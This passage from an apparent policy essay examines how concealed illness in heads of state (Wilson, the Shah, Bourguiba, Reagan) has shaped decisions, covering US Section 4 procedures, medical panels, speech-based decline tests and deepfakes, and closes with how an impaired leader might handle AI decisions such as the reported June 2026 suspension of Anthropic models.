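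None of the seven decisions meets every condition for blaming illness. Wilson's decision comes closest, because he had a documented brain injury and his colleagues begged him to compromise, but he had announced his position before the stroke. Without detailed tests, the lack of a diagnosis for Biden and Trump is weak evidence of health.

The answers also depend on which decision each row covers. A row on the airlift to Israel would show that Nixon decided for himself, and probably rightly, while a row on the Volstead Act would show that Wilson's staff issued a veto without him. A single verdict on a whole term is therefore usually too crude.

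### Concealment, gatekeepers, drift and rigidity

Concealment is the most consistent feature of these cases. All six presidents in *Stricken Before Election* hid or played down their illness, and the FBI intimidated doctors who had talked about Roosevelt's heart. The Hoover Institution notes that four African leaders died in office in 2012 after keeping their illnesses secret and seeking treatment abroad. Boris Yeltsin was the first Russian leader to admit publicly to serious health problems, but only after winning re-election in 1996, according to The Moscow Times.

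Secrecy is poor evidence of impairment, because leaders who governed competently also concealed their illnesses. Leaders often hide illness because they fear losing votes or inviting a challenge. In the British survey, about half of the members who replied would not discuss a mental health problem with their party's whips, the officials who enforce discipline. But Kjell Magne Bondevik, the prime minister of Norway, told the public about his depression in 1998. Poulter and colleagues report that the press and public responded with sympathy, and he later won a second period in office.

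Most of the seriously ill leaders also had a gatekeeper. Edith Wilson, Mao's nephew and Konstantin Chernenko all controlled what reached a sick leader, and Ward's son served as his private secretary. Healthy leaders have gatekeepers too, because nobody can read everything sent to a head of government. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the leader can no longer check what the gatekeeper leaves out.

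Impaired leaders probably leave decisions unmade more often than they act recklessly, but this attracts less attention because a failure to decide usually can't be tied to a date. Wilson left appointments and diplomatic disputes unanswered, and Brezhnev's colleagues could not get economic questions settled. Calvin Coolidge withdrew from much of his work after his son died in 1924. When Congress considered limits on stock speculation, he told reporters that he did not know what the proposal contained. The effect of his grief is hard to measure because he believed in limited government and might not have supported the limits even if his son had lived.

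Rigidity is harder to attribute to illness. Wilson would not accept a reservation under Henry Cabot Lodge's name, and Mao would not let anyone call the Cultural Revolution a mistake, but both men had been stubborn when well. Brezhnev became more pliable as he declined, so illness evidently does not affect all leaders in the same way.

### Where the cases differ

Under personalist rule, power depends more on one person than on offices and rules. When that person is impaired, colleagues have to guess what the leader wants or obey, and the people who relay the leader's words gain influence, as happened when Mao was ill. By contrast, three men who ran their own departments in Brezhnev's Soviet Union could agree on a foreign policy without much help from him, and the US Senate could vote without Wilson.

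In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office of natural causes or accidents. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, for better or worse, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. The study covers death rather than impairment, but it suggests that a leader's condition matters most where rules constrain the leader least. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* raises the same concern about newer nuclear powers, many of which have personalist leaders. Smith and colleagues add that such regimes can hide an illness more easily. They cite Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan, whose cult of personality prevented any real pressure at home over his erratic conduct and absences.

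Autocrats can also make their own illness more dangerous. Stalin's government arrested his physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, in 1952. When Stalin had his final stroke the following March, his frightened guards waited for hours before entering his room.

The speed of an illness also affects how a government copes. Two Israeli prime ministers worked under much the same rules, with very different results. Sharon's stroke in January 2006 left no doubt that he could not govern, and his deputy, Ehud Olmert, took over the same night. Menachem Begin became severely depressed and spent his last year as prime minister, 1982–83, largely isolated at home while Israeli troops were still fighting in Lebanon. He was less impaired than Sharon but went far longer without being replaced. In a slow decline, each week looks much like the last, so there is no obvious day on which colleagues must act.

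When a leader is absent, the result depends mostly on who is left. Nixon slept through the alert of October 1973 while experienced officials managed the crisis. Ward was ill in bed in December 1929 when police in Samoa, which New Zealand then governed, shot and killed 11 people. His ministers and senior civil servants were all away on holiday, and three days passed before the cabinet agreed to send a ship. When a leader is present but reasoning badly, colleagues may see the mistake and still have to carry it out. Muldoon's whip, Don McKinnon, could not stop him from calling the 1984 election, but had someone let down a tyre on Muldoon's car so that he could not drive home.

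## Who notices that a leader is failing, and who can act

The person who notices that a leader is impaired often has no power to act, as Robert Muldoon's whip found in 1984. A common and more pessimistic explanation for inaction is that the people who see the leader most often have the least reason to act, because they lose the most if the leader goes.

| Observer | What they see | What they risk by speaking | What they can do |
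|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Nights, moods, lapses at home | The leader's trust and their own position | Urge resignation; control access |
| Doctor | Symptoms, scans, medicines | Career, and the duty of confidentiality | Refuse to sign a false bulletin |
| Aides | What the leader reads, forgets and avoids | A job that usually ends with the leader's | Work around the leader; warn a superior; leak |
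| Cabinet | Meetings, often short and prepared | Office, and a name for disloyalty | Threaten to resign; in the United States, sign a declaration |
| Legislature | Speeches and occasional visits | Their party's hold on power | Question officials; in some systems, vote the leader out |
| Press | Public appearances and leaks | Access, and sometimes a libel suit | Publish |
| Foreign intelligence | Film, travel, intercepted messages | Its sources | Advise its own government |

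The first three rows mostly fit the pessimistic view. Edith Wilson, Konstantin Chernenko and Mao's nephew all owed their influence to a sick man who stayed in office. But some relatives want a sick leader to rest, as Brezhnev's wife did. People who see a leader every day can also miss a decline because they get used to small changes, so an aide who later swears that the leader seemed fine may be sincere. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* reports that only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have a formal diagnosis, and that about 40% of dementia cases in older adults go undiagnosed, even though few of those people have a staff to hide their condition.

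Aides who notice that a leader is failing can quietly arrange the work so that the leader's condition matters less. During the rescue of an American pilot shot down in Iran in April 2026, Donald Trump's aides reportedly kept him out of the live discussions and updated him at intervals because they thought his reactions would not help (Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026)). This may protect an operation, but it also gives outsiders less evidence of the leader's condition, since the leader has no chance to make a visible mistake.

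Journalists see less than aides and have sometimes agreed not to report what they know. Winston Churchill had a stroke in June 1953, while Anthony Eden, his likely successor, was in hospital in Boston. Churchill's private secretary asked three newspaper owners to keep the news quiet, and they did. His doctors drafted a bulletin that mentioned the circulation of blood in his brain, but two senior ministers removed the phrase, and the public learned only that he needed a complete rest. A party newspaper can also mislead its readers. According to the University of Otago, New Zealand's Labour paper described Michael Joseph Savage as "not only fit, and looking very fit" less than three weeks before he died of cancer in 1940.

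Foreign intelligence services have little reason to deceive themselves about another country's leader, because they lose nothing if that leader loses power. In Responsible Statecraft's *When leaders get sick*, a former CIA officer describes checking foreign politicians for shortness of breath, pallor and slurred words. These signs are better evidence about the heart and lungs than about judgment. The CIA also misread Mao's health for years. A service that learns the truth will usually keep it secret to protect its source, so the leader's own citizens don't benefit.

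### The Shah of Iran's cancer

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, ruled with cancer for nearly five years, and perhaps longer. *The death of an emperor* (Khoshnood and Khoshnood, 2016) uses mainly the letters of Georges Flandrin, a French blood specialist who treated him, to reconstruct how his illness was concealed.

On 9 April 1974 the Shah noticed a swelling under his left ribs. His personal physician, Abdolkarim Ayadi, found an enlarged spleen, and the minister of court, Asadollah Alam, sent for specialists from Paris. Flandrin and his teacher, Jean Bernard, arrived on 1 May and learned only at their hotel who their patient was. They diagnosed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Ayadi insisted that they not tell the Shah. Blood tests then pointed to Waldenström's disease, a slow cancer of the blood that the doctors could name without using the word "cancer".

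According to Flandrin, seven people knew about the illness at first: five doctors, Alam and the Shah, though the Shah may not have understood what he had. Flandrin met him 39 times before the revolution, 35 of them in Iran, and did not tell his own wife where he was going. The doctors used the Shah's private office as a clinic and hid his chemotherapy drug, chlorambucil, in containers for Quinercil, an anti-malaria medicine. In February 1976 they found his spleen swollen again and his blood abnormal. The Shah had been taking real Quinercil instead of chlorambucil, because his valet had ordered it without knowing about the disguise.

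The French doctors told Queen Farah about the cancer in the spring of 1977, without her husband's knowledge. As the designated regent for their teenage son, she needed more than anyone to prepare for the Shah's death, but she had gone three years without being told. The doctors could not have warned the Iranian government without betraying their patient, and Alam's position depended on the Shah. Alam died of cancer in April 1978, before the worst of the crisis.

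How much the Shah knew is uncertain, though he seems to have guessed that he was seriously ill. According to Alam's diary, he asked in July 1977 whether malaria had caused the swelling. But he had begun to involve his wife and son more in state business soon after the swelling appeared, and he told the French president in about 1975 that he would not be in power much longer. Flandrin remembered a meeting at which the doctors meant to tell him bluntly about his illness, and the Shah asked only that they keep him well for two years so that his son could finish his studies and spend a year in Tehran.

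Mass protests began in 1978. The Shah wavered between concessions and martial law, refused to let the army crush the opposition outright, and left Iran on 16 January 1979. His illness may have affected his outlook more than his reasoning. His request for two more years is good evidence that he was planning for a short future, and a dying man who wanted to hand the throne to his son had an extra reason to avoid a massacre. But no doctor recorded a loss of mental function, and he had also wavered when he was young and well. In August 1953 he fled the country after his first attempt to dismiss his prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, failed.

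Accounts conflict on whether American officials knew that the Shah was ill. William Daugherty, a CIA officer, believed that none of them knew, and noted that the Shah always assured Richard Helms, the American ambassador and a former CIA director, that his health was good. The historian Andrew Cooper says that Helms knew about the cancer and told his senior staff. Charles Cogan, who ran the CIA's Near East division, said that French intelligence knew as early as 1972 and American officials by 1976. The 1972 date is hard to believe, because the French doctors first saw the Shah two years later. Others say the British knew from 1974. By September 1975 the *New York Times* had reported rumours in Tehran about his illness.

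Khoshnood and Khoshnood conclude that foreign agencies probably knew the Shah was ill, but they base this mainly on Iran being too important for the agencies not to have looked, which isn't evidence that they found out. More likely, some officials had heard about the illness, and the people who made policy in 1978 did not take it into account in their planning. Their information about Iran was generally poor. *Policy Perception and Misperception* recounts that Vice President Walter Mondale asked at one meeting what an ayatollah was, and that the director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, did not know. On 11 November 1978, President Jimmy Carter wrote to Turner and two other senior officials to complain about the intelligence he was getting.

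If Carter had known that the Shah was dying, he might have pressed him to arrange a regency while he still had some authority, though it is doubtful that the protesters would have accepted one. The harm is clearer in October 1979, when Carter let the Shah into the United States for treatment, and two weeks later Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. A spokesman said that month that the Shah had kept his illness secret in the "best interests" of Iran, according to Time's *But his cancer could be cured*.

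### How Section 4 works

Iran had no one who could lawfully have set the Shah aside. The United States has had a procedure for a president since 1967, in Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) and Just Security describe it in much the same way:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments, so at least eight of them, declare in writing that the president cannot carry out the office. They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The vice president becomes acting president at once.
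2. The president can reply in writing, at any time, that no inability exists.
3. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to disagree. If they do nothing, the president takes back the powers of the office.
4. If they disagree, Congress decides. It has 21 days, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session.
5. The vice president stays in charge only if two thirds of the members voting in each house agree that the president is unable. If either house falls short, or the 21 days run out, the president returns to power.

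If every member votes, the congressional vote in step 5 requires 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators can restore a president. Removal by impeachment needs the same two thirds of the Senate but only a simple majority of the House. Section 4 is therefore the harder way to keep a president from power. It is also less final, because a president who loses the vote keeps the title and can declare himself recovered as often as he likes.

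No one has ever used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. In March 1981, while Reagan was in surgery for a gunshot wound, his aides had the papers ready, but an official locked them in a safe. Presidents have used Section 3 to hand over power themselves for a few hours while under anaesthetic. George W. Bush did so in 2002 and 2007, and Biden in 2021.

The amendment does not define "unable". Lawyers connected with a Yale Law School clinic argue in Just Security that the vice president and cabinet could infer a medical inability from a long pattern of erratic or incoherent conduct without a formal diagnosis, provided they consulted doctors who knew the president's condition. The most common form of decline in old age, in which a president merely slows down, appears less in public and works shorter hours, would probably not qualify, at least until it causes a failure that everybody can see.

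The vice president matters most, because Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment cannot be used without the vice president's consent. Department heads owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss them before they sign. The only one reported to have supported using Section 4 is Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. The Congressional Research Service notes that the amendment also provides no way to act when the vice presidency is vacant, when the vice president is disabled, or when both leaders are disabled at the same time.

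Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment might not have removed Woodrow Wilson in 1919, even if it had existed then. It requires the vice president's agreement, and Thomas Marshall did not want to take over. Wilson could also have contested the finding from his bed, and two thirds of each house probably would not have voted against him after two senators had visited him and found him alert.

### Howard Baker's lunch with Reagan

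White House staff came closest to formally raising Section 4 of the 25th Amendment in March 1987. Reagan's administration had secretly sold arms to Iran, and members of his staff had passed the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan had just replaced his chief of staff with Howard Baker, a former senator. Before starting, Baker sent two of his own people, James Cannon and Thomas Griscom, to find out what was wrong in the White House.

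Cannon interviewed 15 to 20 officials. He told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" described Reagan as inattentive and uninterested, and said he would not read even short papers and preferred to stay in the residence and watch films and television. On 1 March Cannon wrote Baker a memo whose first recommendation was to consider using Section 4. The next day Baker and his aides sat around Reagan at the cabinet table to observe him. Reagan was alert and charming, and Baker decided he was fit to serve (Los Angeles Times' *Removal of Reagan From Office Suggested to Baker* (1988)).

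In Government Executive's *I Assessed a President's Fitness to Serve* (2018), Griscom says that Baker's group asked Reagan about the arms sales and found his answers consistent with what he had already said. The group then met in Baker's office, where Baker gave his opinion first and nobody disagreed. Griscom says Cannon was not at the lunch, but the newspaper, following a book by two journalists, reports that he was there and was surprised by how well Reagan did. Reagan later called the reports of a bid to remove him untrue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Untrue, Reagan Says of Reports of a Bid to Remove Him*.

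This was a weak test because, like the senators' visit to Wilson in 1919, it relied on conversation. Reagan had excelled at conversation all his life, and he was telling a story he had told many times. No doctor took part, and because the new chief of staff spoke first, his subordinates would have had to contradict him to raise a doubt. None of them could have invoked Section 4 in any case.

But the aides' complaints were not strong evidence of dementia either. They described a lack of effort more than a loss of ability, and Reagan had never liked reading long papers. He was recovering from surgery and, by several accounts, depressed about the scandal. His staff also had reason to blame the chaos on him, since many of them had helped cause it. In December he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, which suggests Baker's verdict was accurate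 enough for the year after he gave it.

The episode partly supports and partly weakens the pessimistic view. The officials who had watched Reagan every day had not raised the alarm, but they spoke freely as soon as Cannon asked them. He was a newcomer with no career in Reagan's White House to protect. A new chief of staff, a replacement doctor or a visiting specialist may therefore be a better source of warnings than anyone in the established circle.

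### The rules in other countries

Smith and colleagues find that in many democracies the law on a leader's mental incapacity is badly defined, untested or absent. Neither of the parliamentary systems below has a formal rule.

| Country | Who can find the leader unable | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No one by law; ministers or the leader's party can force a resignation | No automatic successor; the monarch appoints whoever can command the House of Commons |
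| New Zealand | No one by law; the party's members of parliament can replace the leader | The deputy usually acts until the governor-general appoints a successor |
| France | The Constitutional Council, by a majority of its members, if the government asks | The president of the Senate, with an election in 20 to 35 days if the inability is permanent |
| Russia | The constitution mentions lasting ill health but names no one to judge it | The prime minister, with an election within three months |
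| China | No procedure for the party's general secretary, who holds the real power | The Central Committee chooses a new general secretary; the vice president succeeds only to the state presidency |

Britain and New Zealand have a great advantage: a party can drop a prime minister for any reason, without having to prove illness. The British Conservatives removed Margaret Thatcher in 1990 without a medical assessment. The system works less well when a prime minister falls ill suddenly. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, his foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, deputised because Johnson had asked him to. Nobody had settled in advance what Raab could decide alone, including whether he could order the use of military force.

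The French rule is weaker than it looks, because only the government can ask the Constitutional Council to act, and the president appoints the government. Georges Pompidou died in office of Waldenström's disease on 2 April 1974. His face had visibly swollen, and in public statements he blamed influenza. His ministers never asked the Council for a ruling.

In Russia, Boris Yeltsin voluntarily transferred his powers to his prime minister for about a day when he had heart surgery in November 1996. If a Russian president refused to step down, the constitution would provide a ground for removing him but would not clearly give anyone the authority to use it. In China, the Central Committee could in principle replace a general secretary at any time, as its Soviet counterpart could have replaced Brezhnev, but it would be rash for a member to suggest it, for the same reasons as in the Soviet Union.

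### Tunisia, where the doctors served a coup

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence in 1956 and been president for life since 1974. By November 1987 he was at least 84. He had appointed one ambassador to the United Nations and soon afterwards a different one. A foreign resident who saw his last television appearance described it as close to idiocy.

Bourguiba's prime minister, General Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had been in the post for about five weeks. The constitution gave the presidency to the prime minister if the president became incapacitated, but it had no rules for deciding when that had happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced*, troops surrounded the palace after midnight on 7 November. At six in the morning, a commission of doctors chosen by Ben Ali issued its report, apparently at the interior ministry, which he also ran. Half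 an hour later, he announced that Bourguiba was "absolutely incapable" of doing the job. Parliament swore Ben Ali in within hours.

The doctors' one-sentence finding on Bourguiba referred to "consultation, discussion and evaluation" but gave no diagnosis and did not mention an examination. The newspaper reported seven signatories. The CIA's *Tunisia* (1987), a memorandum written nine days later, reported six, some of them Bourguiba's own physicians. The CIA agreed that he had grown feeble, but thought the timing of his removal probably had more to do with his demand that courts retry a group of Islamists and sentence them to death. The agency believed this would have set off new violence.

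Bourguiba was probably impaired, and Ben Ali probably prevented a disaster by removing him, but it was still a coup. Ben Ali himself chose the doctors, commanded the police, received the medical report and became president. He promised democracy and an end to presidencies for life, then ruled until a revolution drove him out in 2011.

Ben Ali is also the clearest exception to the view that insiders have no reason to act. He saw Bourguiba constantly and had the strongest motive of anyone to declare him unfit, because he would succeed him. Insiders who expect to lose their positions when the leader goes tend to keep quiet, while those who expect to take over may speak too soon. Outsiders have reason to distrust both, so the most useful witnesses are people whose careers depend little on the decision, and there are few of them in a leader's household.

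### Medical panels

A standing medical panel is meant to provide such witnesses. Nick Wilson of the University of Otago, who co-wrote the New Zealand study, wants independent assessments of leaders both before and during their time in office. In the United States, Section 4 of the 25th Amendment lets Congress create a body by law to take the cabinet's place, though the president could veto any such law. Jamie Raskin's bill of April 2026 would create one. When the amendment was being drafted, members of Congress considered a body made up of legislators and distinguished public figures, and others have since proposed Supreme Court justices, doctors and the surgeon general.

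Tunisia's experience suggests how to design a medical panel. The members should be appointed before anyone knows who the patient will be, and by someone other than the likely successor. Examinations should follow a fixed timetable, so that nobody has to accuse the leader of being unfit before one can take place. Testing leaders before they take office would also help, because doctors could compare later results with earlier ones. Without those earlier results, doctors could miss a decline, because a clever president can lose a good deal of ability and still score above the average for his age.

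Supporters of panels seldom mention that leaders will tell a doctor less if they know the findings could end their careers. Savage put off surgery to fight an election, and Norman Kirk swore a doctor to secrecy, even though no law threatened either of them with removal. Compulsory examinations might lead some leaders to avoid treatment for depression, or to hide a small stroke when a doctor could have prevented a larger one.

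A panel would also struggle to say how much decline is too much, because doctors can measure how fast someone processes information, but there is no agreed score below which a person cannot be president. It would be sensible for doctors to report on abilities and for elected politicians to decide what to do, though politicians could still ignore a bad report or exaggerate a mild one.

### Listening for decline

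Speech analysis appeals to people who do not trust panels, because anyone can run it on public recordings without the leader's permission. In the best-known study, published in 2015, Visar Berisha and three colleagues compared 46 of Reagan's news conferences with 101 of George H. W. Bush's and found that Reagan's language had changed. Reagan announced in 1994 that he had Alzheimer's disease. His doctors and senior aides told a medical reporter, quoted in Language Log's *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech*, that they had noticed no change in his mind while he was president.

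If the study is right, computer analysis detected a change in Reagan's language that the people around him had missed. But the researchers already knew which man had become ill. With one patient and one healthy comparison, they could not rule out that Reagan's language changed because of age, low spirits, hearing loss or two years of questions about a scandal. Ulla Petti, a language researcher at Cambridge, notes that few studies have followed the speech of people who later developed Alzheimer's, because recordings from the years before diagnosis are scarce.

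Newer studies test larger groups. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) pooled the results of 54 of them in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*. Speech tests correctly identified 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment (sensitivity) and 77% of healthy people (specificity). Results varied widely between studies. In an American study with 14 patients, the tests correctly identified only 44% of the patients but 95% of the healthy volunteers. In a Japanese study with 46 patients, the figures were 88% and 87%.

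Most of the volunteers described a picture, retold a story or listed animals, whereas a president answering reporters chooses what to talk about, repeats lines he has used before, and can end the session when he likes. The comparison groups were also easier to tell apart than a doctor's patients. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* points out that researchers usually test such tools on people who are either healthy or already diagnosed, but a doctor has to distinguish early disease from normal ageing, depression, poor sleep and the effects of medicines. A tired leader on sedatives might fail such a test because of problems that a week's rest would cure.

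Even a much better test would raise many false alarms, because most leaders are not impaired. Suppose that one leader in ten is, and that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 leaders, 100 are impaired and the test catches 90 of them. The other 900 are healthy, and it wrongly flags 10% of those, which is also 90. Half of the 180 positive results are therefore wrong. In general, the share of positives that are correct is

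sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of leaders who are impaired. With the pooled figures from Jafari and colleagues, the test would flag 80 impaired leaders and 207 healthy ones, so about 72% of its positives would be wrong.

Repeating the test is of limited help. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of positive results that are correct from 50% to 90%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. A healthy leader who has always rambled will probably fail both. Repetition also gives each leader more chances to fail. If the errors were independent, a healthy president who took the test once a year for eight years would have a 57% chance of at least one false positive.

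Negative results are more reliable. Under the same assumptions, only 10 of the 820 leaders whom the 90% test cleared would be impaired. A positive result might reasonably prompt a proper examination, but publishing it as a finding would mislead people about as often as it informed them. A leader's opponents would publish it anyway, and could keep trying different programs and recordings until they got the result they wanted.

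### Artificial text, voices and faces

Every test of a leader's language depends on the words being the leader's own. Speechwriters have always made this uncertain, but they can also reveal who wrote what. Chernyaev, for example, recorded in his diary that several officials worked on the answers about Afghanistan that *Pravda* published as Brezhnev's in 1980. A single aide who controls access to a leader could now use a language model and the leader's old letters to produce statements, posts and written interviews in the right style without telling anyone else. Historians who compared that leader's letters over ten years, as researchers did with George III's, might miss a decline because software had written the later ones.

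Video is harder to fake convincingly, but real footage can be edited to make a leader seem healthier. Editing software can remove the pauses and fillers that speech tests measure, and can replace slurred words using a copy of the speaker's voice. It can also generate an entire short address. Live video calls are no longer reliable evidence either. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

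Suspicion can do harm even when a video of a leader is real. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018, and his government at first said that he was tired. At the New Year it released a video address in which his face looked stiff and he hardly blinked. Opponents called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the national radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. The coup failed within hours. Later technical examinations found no sign of manipulation, and a stroke would explain his appearance. Because the government had been evasive for months, it could not use a genuine recording to prove that its president was alive and working.

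The same tools can also help a leader whose mind is sound. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress from Virginia, lost much of her voice to a degenerative brain disease. In July 2024 she addressed the House through a computer copy of it and told her colleagues what she was using. In 1975 Mao could still argue but could barely pronounce a word. Such a device might have helped him a good deal, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to fake statements from him. The safest check on a leader is still an unscripted, in-person meeting with people the gatekeeper did not choose, and it should last long enough to require the leader to change their mind about something.

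## How an impaired leader would affect high-stakes decisions about AI

Nobody has shown that a head of state made an important decision about artificial intelligence (AI) while impaired. Any assessment of the danger therefore has to be based on Wilson, Brezhnev and other impaired leaders, who never faced such decisions. The comparison is most useful for the few AI decisions that one person can make, often in secret and relying on a few advisers.

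### Which decisions reach a head of state

Companies choose which AI models to train, and officials handle most regulation, but some decisions can reach the national leader. The table lists five kinds of these decisions in the United States and China, and who could make them as of December 2026. Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model.

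| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Halting or permitting a dangerous system | No law deals with it directly; the Commerce Department has used export controls | Regulators can suspend a public AI service; party leaders can direct the regulators |
| Answering a rival's apparent lead, or a theft of model weights | The president can order sanctions, covert action and, within limits, force | The party's top leadership and the Central Military Commission, both under Xi Jinping |
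| Making an agreement with a rival | The president can make a political commitment alone; a treaty needs the Senate | Xi can make a commitment; the legislature ratifies important treaties |
| Allowing AI in nuclear command | The president, though Congress can legislate; the president alone can order a launch | The Central Military Commission |
| Using emergency powers over firms | The president can compel some production and restrict some dealings; courts can review this | Broad powers over companies; the courts answer to the party |

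Chinese law gives these powers to institutions, but Xi heads the most important of them. He is general secretary of the party, president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, and he leads the party commission that supervises the internet regulator. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. In a crisis, the party's leaders could decide in private and have the regulator issue the order, so the published rules are a poor guide to how much would depend on Xi's own judgment.

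### The American halt of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable new AI models. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, companies could give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before sharing it with partners, down from 90 in the original proposal. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

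Ten days later the government forced two models off the market anyway. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

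Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and attributed it to the Commerce Department. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). It never explained the restrictions, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

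Two weeks after the halt began, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the president's permission in practice, though no law requires it. The think tank is hostile to Trump but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. By 13 October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers.

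The think tank attributes all this control to Trump, but the Commerce Department issued the June directive. None of these reports establishes whether Trump ordered the halt, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The last attribution question, whether a decision passed through the leader at all, therefore has no public answer in this case, even though it is recent and reporters covered it closely.

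Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar its products from defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s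 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

The appeals court ruled seven months after the dispute began. It considered whether the Pentagon had sufficient grounds, and had no reason to examine whether the president was thinking clearly. A confused president's order could pass the same test if a department's lawyers wrote good reasons for it.

### Agreements between leaders

DW quotes the White House as saying that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never jointly said this before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither government had been about to hand the decision to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Nothing suggests that Biden's age affected the agreement,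 which was easy to reach because both sides wanted human control.

Trump and Xi extended the idea in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that humans must stay in control of military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

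Both commitments require a person to be in charge, but not that the person be fit, so a leader who was drunk or had dementia would still meet them. In the United States, that person is the president alone, an arrangement that Nick Wilson of the University of Otago calls a "nuclear monarchy".

Agreements between leaders also depend on what each remembers agreeing to. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two men had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "AI". This difference is trivial, but a leader who could not remember a private conversation would have to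 rely on an aide's account of it, or the rival's.

### What each kind of impairment would do

Rigidity does the most harm when the evidence is changing quickly. Wilson opposed joining the League with reservations in June 1919 and still opposed Lodge's version in March 1920, but the treaty had not changed in between. The Commerce Department reversed its halt in 18 days. A rigid president might have kept it for a year, or refused it from the start after promising that nothing would slow American AI.

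A leader on stimulants, as Eden was during Suez, might retaliate too soon after a theft of model weights. Investigators often need days or weeks to establish who broke into a network, and retaliation can't recover a file that thieves have already copied. The company's engineers, not the leader, would have to act quickly to stop a transfer still under way. Brief impairment, such as Nixon's on the evening of 11 October 1973, need not do damage if staff can postpone the decision until morning.

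Staff could easily make decisions for an impaired president, because they already hold some of the authority. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the June order gives the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a specific role in choosing which models the review covers. An experienced official might well decide better than an ailing president, as in the alert of October 1973. Dealing with a rival would be harder for a proxy, because Xi could not be sure that Trump, once recovered, would honor a promise from Wiles or Bessent.

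A gatekeeper could also easily keep a warning from the president, because very few people would have to be excluded. CSIS also notes that the agencies with much of the government's technical expertise, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments, have only consulting roles under the order. Company chiefs can reach the president directly. Trump talked with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a G7 meeting in France on 17 June, five days after the government halted the models of OpenAI's main competitor. The conversation was not improper, but an executive could easily persuade a president in the condition of Brezhnev, who at his hunting lodge tended to agree with whoever had spoken to him last.

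Judging by the earlier cases, the most likely pattern is probably drift, in which the leader leaves decisions unmade. Its effect depends on what the rules prescribe when nobody decides. Under the voluntary review, a company can release its model if the president never gets round to objecting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, still before Congress, that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model was released, so the same neglect could stop releases altogether.

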